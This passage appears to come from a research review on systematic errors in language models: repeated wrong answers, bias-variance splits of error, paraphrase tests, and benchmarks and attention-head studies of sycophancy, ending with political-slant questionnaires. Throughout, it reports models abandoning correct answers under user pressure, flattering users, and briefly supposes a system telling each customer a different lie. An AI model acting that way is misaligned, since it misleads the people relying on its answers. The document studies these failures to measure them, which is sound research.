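Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at finding inconsistent errors and the worst at finding self-consistent ones. Across the four models and two datasets, its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and six of the eight scores were below chance. Scores below 0.5 follow from AUROC counting each tie as half a correct ranking. If every self-consistent error had an entropy of exactly 0, and so did 92% of the right answers, an error would tie with a right answer in 92% of comparisons and have lower entropy in the rest. The AUROC would be $0.92/2 = 0.46$.

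The failure of semantic entropy therefore almost follows from the definition, because Tan and colleagues picked out errors on which the samples agreed, then tested a method that measures disagreement. The results for the other methods are more informative, because the definition did not guarantee that they would do badly. A model's own assessment of its answer was a much weaker guide to self-consistent errors than to inconsistent ones. The same was true of its internal states, although classifiers that used them stayed well above chance.

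The improvement in the table's last row comes from adding a second model, which reads the first model's answer. Each model has a classifier that checks its internal states for signs of error, and the final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighted average left out the first model's score. This suggests that the gain comes largely from the second model knowing more, and not from signs that the first model had a correct answer it wasn't giving.

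### Newer models and reasoning

Tan and colleagues tested only models released in 2024, none of which was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long working before it answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how such working affects repeated errors. Althoubi used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in which reasoning can be turned on or off without changing anything else about the model. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one would not isolate the effect, because the two usually also differ in training and size. The test covered five sets of mathematics, science and general questions, with eight samples per question.

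Althoubi's collision index is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from a model's wrong answers to the same question, coincide. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if six of eight answers are wrong, and of those six, four are 12 and two are 15, the index is $(4\times3 + 2\times1)/(6\times5)$, or about 0.47. If all six were 12, it would be 1.

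The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. On 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's index rose from 0.379 to 0.509, and the number of different answers it gave fell from 522 to 339. Higher accuracy could explain part of the increase, since a model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong and those that remain may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only the problems that each mode got wrong at least twice, and the index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

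With reasoning, wrong answers were more often the same, but the number of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right also fell, by a factor of 2.7 on average. Overall, reasoning did not make majority voting clearly less useful. A user of a reasoning model will see fewer errors, but when the model is wrong, asking again is more likely to produce the same wrong answer.

Althoubi's figures give only limited support to the idea that larger models repeat their errors more. With reasoning off, the index was slightly lower for the larger Qwen3 model on all five sets. With reasoning on, it was lower on three and higher on two. These results are a reason not to treat the size trend that Tan and colleagues found as a general law. They don't contradict it, because Tan and colleagues counted questions on which every answer was wrong in the same way, whereas the index describes how wrong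 answers are distributed when there are at least two.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) investigated why wrong answers agree. One simple explanation is that a model has a stable preference on each question. If it has a 70% chance of choosing wrong option C each time, most of a batch of 50 independent answers will be C. Zhang and colleagues estimated these preferences from other batches of answers to the same question, simulated independent draws from them, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement. For five open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the real agreement. This is expected if the conditions were fixed, because separate samples then share only the model's preference.

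For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, stable preferences reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions, but only 59–78% on competition mathematics. Allowing the preference to differ between batches more than made up the shortfall. The batches came from public data. Althoubi notes that members of a graduate course had submitted them without logging the model version, and the records also omit the temperature. Some of the differences between batches may therefore reflect different settings, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the model from the effects of how people sampled it. An evaluator who pools such data could mistake a change of settings for noise in the model.

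Althoubi also reports two of Ding's findings from the same GPT-4.1 data. On the science questions where more than 80% of the answers agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list rather than its content. A model that picks the third option regardless of its content makes a systematic error, but it isn't really asserting the same falsehood each time.

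Consistency can also be a warning sign when the prompts are related but not identical. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that the more consistently models applied a concept across such prompts, the more vulnerable they tended to be to clinician-validated mistakes. The link remained after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance.

### Dividing each error into bias and variance

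Tan and colleagues put every error into one of two classes. Hägele and colleagues instead divide the error on each question into squared bias and variance, and report error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total. They estimate both parts from at least 30 samples. On their multiple-choice tests, the samples come from ten sets of worked examples with three samples each, so the variance includes sensitivity to irrelevant context as well as chance.

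One of their formulas uses the Brier score, which turns each answer into a list of numbers. If there are four options and A is right, the correct list is $y = (1,0,0,0)$, and a model that chooses B gives $f = (0,1,0,0)$. With $\bar f$ as the average of the model's lists, the expected error is

$$E\|y-f\|^2 = \|y-\bar f\|^2 + E\|f-\bar f\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A model that always chooses B has a squared bias of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ and no variance. A model that guesses uniformly has an average list of $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, so its squared bias is $0.75^2 + 3\times0.25^2 = 0.75$. Each guess is as far from that average as the correct answer is, so the variance is also 0.75.

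| What the model does (A is correct) | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses among all four options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| States a 25% probability for every option, every time | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Chooses A 95% of the time and B 5% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

The guessing model favours no option, but half its error counts as bias. "Bias" in this formula means only that the average answer is some distance from the truth, and both ignorance and a preferred falsehood create such a distance. The model that states 25% for every option shows this even more clearly. Its answers express ignorance, yet it has the same error-incoherence as a model that always asserts B. A model could give such answers in practice, since Hägele and colleagues' main multiple-choice results for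 commercial models come from prompts that asked for a probability for each option.

The measure is also a poor guide to whether a model's wrong answers match each other. If a model is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time and always chooses the same wrong option, its error-incoherence under the Brier formula is $1-e$. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it is $1-2e/3$. When the model is wrong 10% of the time, these values are 0.90 and about 0.93. An evaluator could learn very little from this difference about whether a usually accurate model was repeating one falsehood.

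For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues use a formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They report that the different formulas give qualitatively similar trends, but scores on a single question can differ a lot. The model in the table that scores 0.6 under the Brier formula scores more than 0.999 under the Kullback–Leibler formula.

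### Reasoning length and model size

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the software repairs, the researchers measured error by which automated tests the model's code failed. For the safety questions that had no answer options, they could measure how much the answers varied in meaning, but not bias, because they had no target to compare the answers with.

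The researchers sorted the questions by how much reasoning the models wrote and found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so to control for difficulty, the researchers also split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning. Software repairs that took more steps showed the same pattern. But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that tells models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

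The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. It is unclear what this implies for factual statements, which involve no such step-by-step search.

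They also averaged the probabilities from several of o4-mini's answers to each question. As the theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias did not change.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: how far a model's behaviour departs on average from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. Suppose developers reward an assistant for user approval, hoping to make it helpful, and users approve of flattery. An assistant that flatters everyone meets its training objective perfectly, so all its bias comes from the objective. Hägele and colleagues believe the tasks they tested had no meaningful problem of this kind, but they worry that it would dominate the error wherever an objective is badly specified. Their results are therefore weak evidence about sycophancy or political slant, because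 a faulty objective is one of the main suspected causes of both.

### Objections to error-incoherence

Critics pointed out that error-incoherence, being a share, does not measure the amount of bias. Two models can each have a squared bias of 0.02, but if the first has no variance and the second has a variance of 0.18, their error-incoherence is 0 and 0.9. The second model also has ten times the total error. Removing its noise would improve it but also make its errors look more systematic.

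Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. In their revised blog post about the paper, they explain that they are measuring the composition of error, not its frequency. They have also argued that composition matters in its own right, because if a model's failures are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is unlikely to stay the same from one instance to the next. This is a reasonable reply if the concern is an AI system carrying out a long plan. It is less convincing for false statements, because a small bias can mislead many people in the same direction without any plan, however much noise surrounds it.

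Another objection to the link with reasoning length is that harder tasks produce more mistakes of every kind, while consistent pursuit of the wrong goal shouldn't be expected to increase with difficulty, so variance will make up a larger share of the error. The comparison within each question was meant to answer this. One critic has argued that it doesn't fully succeed, because on many questions a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while longer arguments could support any of them. Long answers would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering it, and the correlation would not show that longer reasoning makes models less consistent. The experiment with reasoning budgets gives this doubt some support, since deliberately lengthening the reasoning had, if anything, the opposite effect.

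A third criticism is that variation can be deliberate. A good poker player bluffs at random, and someone who looked only at variance would call the play incoherent. They would make the same mistake about a system that tells each customer a different lie.

### How both findings can hold

Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors persist as models grow, while Hägele and colleagues found that errors on hard tasks become more varied. These results conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues used short factual questions and models that answered without long reasoning. If scattered errors on such questions disappear as models grow and repeated ones remain, variance should usually make up a smaller share of the error. Hägele and colleagues found this decrease on easy general knowledge questions. They found an increase mainly on hard questions with long reasoning, which Tan and colleagues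 did not study.

Althoubi found that turning reasoning on made wrong answers more alike. This result is easier to reconcile than it looks, because turning reasoning on is a different change from extending it. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue reasoning past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

The two measures also treat right answers differently. The collision index leaves them out, whereas error-incoherence counts switching between right and wrong answers as variance. Suppose that, with reasoning off, a model is always wrong on a four-option question and spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options. Its expected collision index and its error-incoherence under the Brier formula are both 1/3. With reasoning on, it is right half the time and otherwise always chooses the same wrong option, B. The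 collision index rises to 1 because every wrong answer is now the same, and error-incoherence rises to 1/2 because the model now switches between the right answer and B. An evaluator using the collision index could therefore report that reasoning made the model's errors more uniform, while one using error-incoherence could report from the same answers that it made them more random.

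## Rewording the question and changing what the user believes

Fifteen identical answers to one prompt may reflect the prompt's wording as much as the question itself. Paraphrasing the question can show whether a wrong answer persists when the wording changes. But because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, it doesn't test whether answers shift in a particular direction. Paired prompts can test this, for example by changing only the opinion the user states.

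### Paraphrase tests

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word instead of writing an answer. A model might have to complete both "Seinfeld premiered on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on" with the name of a television network. The researchers collected 328 such sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact and defined consistency as the share of pattern pairs for which the model predicts the same answer. The most consistent model, a large version of BERT, scored 61.1%. It got 48.1% of the facts right with one standard pattern, but only 29.5% right with all of the patterns for that fact.

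For comparison, the researchers included a rule that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, so all its errors were systematic. On facts that the large BERT model never got right, its answers still matched in 48.1% of pairs of wordings, so a new wording produced the same mistake nearly half the time. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since the models could choose only from a limited list of answers.

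In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, which answer in free text, on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that barely differed from the original or changed its meaning. The models answered without random sampling.

Average accuracy usually changed by 5 percentage points or less, even though the grades on many individual questions changed. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording, and its majority result over all the wordings was right equally often. But the two results received different grades on 23.1% of the questions, compared with 9.1% for GPT-4.1. Qwen's accuracy stayed the same because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The possible grades were correct, incorrect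 and not attempted, so some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more stable, and so were models that reasoned before answering.

These grades don't show how many errors were systematic, because every wrong answer gets the same grade. For the mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numbers themselves and treated each different wrong number as a separate answer. An evaluator looking for repeated falsehoods would need to distinguish between wrong factual answers in the same way.

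### Rewording compared with resampling

The same research group later measured how much answers vary with the wording of a question and how much with random sampling. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers per wording. On TruthfulQA, two of Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording produced more disagreement than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

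These two rates are enough to separate the sources of variation. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers correctly under a given wording. Two samples of that wording differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$. Averaged over wordings and questions, the rate for different wordings exceeds the rate for the same wording by twice the variance of $p$ across wordings of the same question:

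$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

For Qwen-3 8B, the difference is 10.6 of the 17.2 points, so about 62% of the variation within a question came from wording and the rest from the random draw. An evaluator who only repeated one prompt would miss most of this variation and could mistake an effect of wording for a stable error.

In the group's larger experiment, which covered more than twenty models, the median model's success depended on the wording for 55% of TruthfulQA questions. The figure was 6% for SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, because the models got most of them wrong however the researchers phrased them. Questions that a model fails under every wording are a good place to look for systematic errors, but failing every time isn't enough to establish one, since the model may give a different wrong answer each time or decline to answer.

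Some of the apparent instability may come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the group's checks on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. If 3% of paraphrases changed the meaning, a set of seven would contain at least one faulty paraphrase 19% of the time ($1-0.97^7$). Faulty paraphrases matter most for measures that count any disagreement within a set. In the earlier study, 15% of GPT-4.1's sets of grade-school mathematics problems contained conflicting grades, but the majority result differed from the original on only 3.1% of problems. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check of the paraphrases did not change their conclusions.

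Another approach is to search for the wording most likely to cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that lead other models into factual errors. Larger models made fewer errors on a single paraphrase but still failed on some of the worst paraphrases. Such a search can find a weakness that ordinary paraphrases miss, but it can't show how often users would run into it.

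### Counting which way answers move

A directional score needs a count of where the answers go as well as how many change. Let $T$ be the number of answers that change to the user's stated view, $A$ the number that change in any other way, and $N$ the number of questions. The score is

$$S = \frac{T-A}{N}$$

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 four-option questions. An evaluator asks each question again, this time with the user saying that a particular wrong answer is right. The model switches to that wrong answer on 18 questions and to a different wrong answer on 3. The score is $(18-3)/100$, or 15 percentage points.

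To interpret this score, the evaluator also has to repeat the neutral question. Suppose that doing so produces the results in the middle column.

| Result on the second asking | Neutral question repeated | User states a wrong view |
|---|---|---|
| Still correct | 94 | 79 |
| Changes to the wrong answer the user names | 2 | 18 |
| Changes to another wrong answer | 4 | 3 |
| Directional score | −2 points | +15 points |

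Six answers would have changed even without the user's opinion. Adding the opinion raised the number of answers that match it from 2 to 18, and raised the score by 17 points. The 3 changes to other wrong answers are not evidence of sycophancy, since 4 such changes occurred without the opinion. If no question is counted in both the 2 and the 18, the increase of 16 has a standard error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

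*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports a simpler statistic, the share of correct answers that become incorrect after the user states a belief. In the example, this would be 21%. A developer can use it to see how much accuracy the model loses when the user states a belief, but it combines the 18 answers that adopted the user's view with the 3 that didn't.

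A model with no sycophancy can score below zero. If a correct answer changes at random to one of three wrong options, it matches the user's choice only a third of the time, so 21 random changes would give about 7 matches and 14 other answers, for a score of −7. Without the repeated question, an evaluator might assume that such a model would score zero.

The opposite can happen if the user names an error that the model tends to make anyway. Suppose that 5 of the 6 changes on the repeated question were to the named answer. The baseline would then be +4, and the opinion would have added only 11 points. In one test, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used the model's next-best guess as the user's wrong answer (*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*). This is a sensible way to collect cases of yielding, but it would overstate how often a randomly chosen wrong opinion changes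 an answer.

Repeating the question still doesn't control for the extra words in the second prompt. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it did so 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, comparing each effect with that of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests reached significance.

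An equal number of changes does not rule out a directional error, however. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's output on item $i$, $d_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the edit, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70. This rises to 0.75 when the user believes "yes" and falls to 0.65 when the user believes "no". Then $\beta$ is 0.05, although the model's most likely answer never changes. When the researchers used this method on models that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, they found a clear directional gender bias, even where the effects were small.

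### Benchmarks for sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shaped most later tests of sycophancy. According to Chen and colleagues, it distinguishes four kinds of behaviour: tailoring feedback to the user's preferences, backing down when asked "Are you sure?", adopting an answer the user suggests, and repeating the user's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also linked sycophancy to preference tuning, because both human raters and the models trained on their choices sometimes favoured agreeable answers over correct ones.

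*SycEval*, by Fanous and colleagues (2025), introduced a standard procedure for testing how models respond to disagreement. The description here follows *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test. A model answers a mathematics or medical question, and a scripted user then objects. The objection has four levels of strength, each adding to the one before: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification, and an invented citation. GPT-4o grades the answers before and after the objection. A change from wrong to right counts as "progressive" sycophancy, and a change from right to wrong as "regressive".

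Fanous and colleagues also varied the timing of the objection, and reported more sycophancy when it came before the model's answer (61.75%) than after it (56.52%). Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that the two conditions differed in more than timing. At the two weakest levels, the early objection named an answer that the user preferred, while the late one only told the model it was wrong. They therefore added a late objection that also named an answer. Across five combinations of model and task, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 points. When both objections named an answer, the early one had less effect than the late one in three of the five combinations, the reverse of what Fanous and colleagues reported.

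Part of the effect of naming may come from the measure itself, because a model that gives in to a bare objection has to guess which answer the user has in mind. The audit still shows why paired prompts must differ in only one respect. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the format of the reply from the objection to the original question, one small model gave in 19 points more often and another 8 points less often on the same 36 questions. A ranking of the two models could therefore depend on where that instruction appears, which has nothing to do with what the user believes.

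They took 20 samples per question because a model's most likely reply can hide sycophancy. If a model gives in to the user in 20% of samples, its most likely reply is still to keep its answer, so a test using only that reply would record no sycophancy.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2026) covers what it calls social sycophancy, or excessive protection of the user's self-image. Evaluators often have no factual answer to check in these cases. If someone describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was at fault, the right verdict may be open to dispute. An evaluator could still use paired prompts that describe the same quarrel from each person's side, and see whether the model supports whoever is asking. If it tells both people that they were entirely right, at least one reply is wrong, even if the evaluator doesn't know which.

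*SycEval* would miss some of this behaviour. *FIGS* points out that a model can add undeserved praise or examine the user's premises less critically and still pass, because its correct answer hasn't changed.

### When changing an answer is justified

*SycEval* reports progressive and regressive changes separately but adds them together in its overall sycophancy rate. Suppose that, across 100 answers, one model corrects 45 errors and introduces 15, while another corrects 15 and introduces 45. The first ends up with 30 more correct answers and the second with 30 fewer, but their overall rates are the same. *FIGS* also objects that this rate counts correcting an error after a valid challenge as the same failure as yielding to pressure without evidence.

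A model that adopted whatever answer the user named would correct all its errors if the user was always right, so a correction isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement either. An evaluator has to include both correct and incorrect users to find out whether a model is responding to the content of an objection. If the model accepts 60% of correct suggestions and 18% of incorrect ones, it is distinguishing between them to some extent. If it accepts 40% of both, its corrections depend entirely on whether the user happens to be right. The comparison should use questions on which the model is about equally certain, because it is probably less certain of its wrong answers and so more likely to change them whatever the user suggests.

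Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, test the effects of pressure and evidence separately. For each question, they write two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. The user then pressures the model, to varying degrees, to accept one of those answers. A model is independent of pressure if, with the evidence fixed, its responses have the same probabilities with or without the pressure. It is responsive to evidence if, with the pressure fixed, its responses change when the evidence does. A model that never changes its answer would be independent of pressure but not responsive to evidence.

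Mohsin and colleagues call a failure on either test sycophancy. This is a broad use of the word, because a model that ignores good evidence may not be favouring the user. But it is useful to measure the two failures separately, since developers who only reduced the number of changed answers could end up with a model that no argument can correct.

The line between pressure and evidence is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Mohsin and colleagues treat an explanation of how a drug behaves in the body as evidence, and an instruction to agree because the user is a doctor as pressure. Yet a doctor's opinion about a drug is some evidence that the opinion is true. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a model gives A a probability of 60%. A user who is right 80% of the time on such questions says that the answer is B. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of B become

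$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 2.7$$

which is a probability of about 73%, so changing the answer is reasonable. If the model had started at 99% for A, the same opinion would raise the probability of B only to about 4%. Giving in would then be hard to justify unless the user offered a reason. The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that it knows how reliable the user is, and both assumptions are often false. But it shows why an evaluator should record how certain a model was before the user objected.

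### Tests of models released in 2026

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how a line added by the user changes the verdicts of eleven commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In their main test, a model judges whether an action in one of 240 short moral stories is wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replay the conversation with the user's line added and ask for the verdict again. In the control, they leave out the line and keep everything else the same. They measure the line's effect as the difference between how often the verdict changes with the line and how often it changes without it. These are changes in moral judgement, so the researchers don't count them as errors.

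Some of the lines state the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, while others challenge the model's answer without offering a verdict. A model's reaction to one kind was almost no help in predicting its reaction to the other. The average correlation between model rankings was 0.82 for different opinion lines and 0.88 for different polite challenges, but −0.01 between an opinion line and a challenge.

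| Model | Increase in changed verdicts after a fairly confident opposing opinion | Increase after a mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

GPT-5-mini would rank as far more sycophantic than Claude Haiku 4.5 on a benchmark using lines that state an opinion, but the order would reverse if the lines only asked the model to reconsider. The separation between the two kinds of line was somewhat weaker but still present when the researchers repeated the test with 80 new stories and reworded lines.

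Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict 21 times before applying any pressure. Averaged over ten of the models, the opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the samples were divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. Careful updating would produce a similar pattern, since an opinion should matter more when the answer is uncertain. But even on stories where all its samples had agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 points more often than in the control. A model can therefore give the same answer every time it is asked neutrally and still abandon it when a user disagrees. The opposing opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5 in either group of stories.

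The researchers also replayed conversations in which the model had first given a verdict it rarely gave. In nine of the ten models, an opposing opinion made changes from these verdicts 32.5 to 76.8 points more frequent. But the models tended to change them almost regardless of what the user said next. An evaluator who didn't know each model's usual verdict could mistake a return to that verdict for deference to the user.

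Even the form of a question can make models' views appear to shift in a particular direction. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no answer, the models said "no" more often under pressure. Answering "no" to "Was the action wrong?" and to "Was the action acceptable?" gives opposite verdicts, so an evaluator who used only one of these questions might mistake a tendency to say "no" for a change in moral view.

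They also used arithmetic problems, which have known answers. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. Counting changed answers would not distinguish between these two behaviours.

### What happens inside a model

Chen and colleagues looked for the causes of these differences inside three openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user stated a particular wrong answer. They then examined the model's attention heads, which are components in each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They copied the output of individual heads from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it, and checked how far this restored the correct answer.

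In Llama-3.1-8B, information about the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt at around layer 12, several layers before the model selected an answer. A few attention heads carried most of this information. The test included only questions that the model had answered sycophantically, and replacing the output of four of these heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Switching heads off also removed much of the sycophancy, with little loss of accuracy on questions that didn't include an opinion.

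Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the researchers had the model answer in free text, when the user stated the opinion after the model's first answer, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user only expressed doubt by asking "Are you sure?", just four of the ten stayed the same. The correlation between the heads' effects fell to 0.27, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 for the other variations. Several of the heads that mattered only when the user expressed doubt encoded the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, whereas the heads that carry a stated opinion steer the model towards the answer the user prefers.

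This difference may also matter for honesty. When the user stated an opinion, the heads that retrieve the answer encoded the user's wrong answer, so the model may not have been retrieving the correct one and then withholding it. When the user only expressed doubt, some of the heads still contained the correct answer. Neither finding settles whether the model believed what it said. Gupta and colleagues also cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues that describes sycophancy as a late override of a correct internal representation. That description fits less well with the first finding.

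The attention heads that respond to opinions come only partly from assistant training. Seven of the ten most important in Llama-3.1-8B were also among the top ten in its base model. But after assistant training, the ten strongest had on average more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

All this evidence comes from small models, and one of the three, Gemma-2-9B, gave in to bare doubt too rarely for the researchers to analyse. Huang and Zhang tested closed models, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the same heads explain their results. Different heads could also have a common cause in training. Even so, the two studies, with very different methods, both find that yielding to an opinion and yielding to bare doubt are largely separate, so a developer who reduces one can't assume that the other has fallen too.

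The two behaviours also need different scores. Suppose a model correctly answers "helium" to 100 versions of a question. When the user then asks "Are you sure?", the model changes its answer 30 times, ten times each to hydrogen, neon and argon. This loss of accuracy is systematic, since it follows whenever the user expresses doubt. The wrong answers still look like random error, because the user has stated no view for them to move toward. An evaluator would find the systematic error by comparing how often the model abandons correct answers with and without the challenge.

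## Measuring political slant when the truth is disputed

By changing the user's stated opinion, evaluators can show that a model tells people what they want to hear, but this test misses a model that gives everyone the same one-sided answer. To call that answer biased, an evaluator needs a standard to compare it with, and on many political questions people don't agree on one. The number of executions in Texas last year has a true value, but whether to abolish the death penalty has no answer that both sides accept.

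Political slant can appear in claims that have a right answer. An evaluator could check a model's figures on how much crime immigrants commit against the statistics, and errors that repeatedly favoured one side would be directional. A model can also lean towards one side without stating anything false, by using that side's vocabulary, leaving out the other side's best argument, refusing the other side's requests, or offering an opinion. Evaluators need a different standard for these cases, usually whether the model treats both sides alike or whether readers find its answers neutral.

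### Questionnaires that force an answer

Many early studies gave models political quizzes written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular example, has 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), but it does not measure error.

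Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how far that position depends on the way researchers ask. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pushed models to pick one of the options. Without such an instruction, none of the ten models they tested gave valid answers to more than 75.8% of the propositions, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one valid answer. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 presented arguments for both sides. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, its choice is weak evidence about the model.

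They then put the propositions to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with ten slightly different opening questions, such as "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion". GPT-3.5's position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. That is farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. The direction of the lean was therefore systematic across wordings, but its size was partly noise. A one-point difference between two models would mean little if each had answered only one version.

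Changing the format had a more regular effect. When the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance, GPT-3.5's majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions, and Mistral's on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. About two thirds of the changes that affected the economic axis moved the models to the right. This shift is systematic, but it may have little to do with politics. If a model disagrees more readily in an essay than on a form, the direction it moves on the chart depends on how the propositions are worded.

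*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on many different questionnaires. This agreement supports a claim about the direction of the models' slant, but questionnaires with the same forced format may also share its distortions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving political quizzes to seven chatbots and reports that all except Elon Musk's Grok had changed little in response to shifting politics in Washington.

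Forced choices can also exaggerate a lean. A model that gives the Democrat a probability of 52% in each of 500 races will choose the Democrat 500 times if it always states its most likely answer. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, and told them not to hedge. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. This is nearly implied by the first two figures, which allow at most 11% agreement in two-party races (8% on Democrats and 3% on Republicans).

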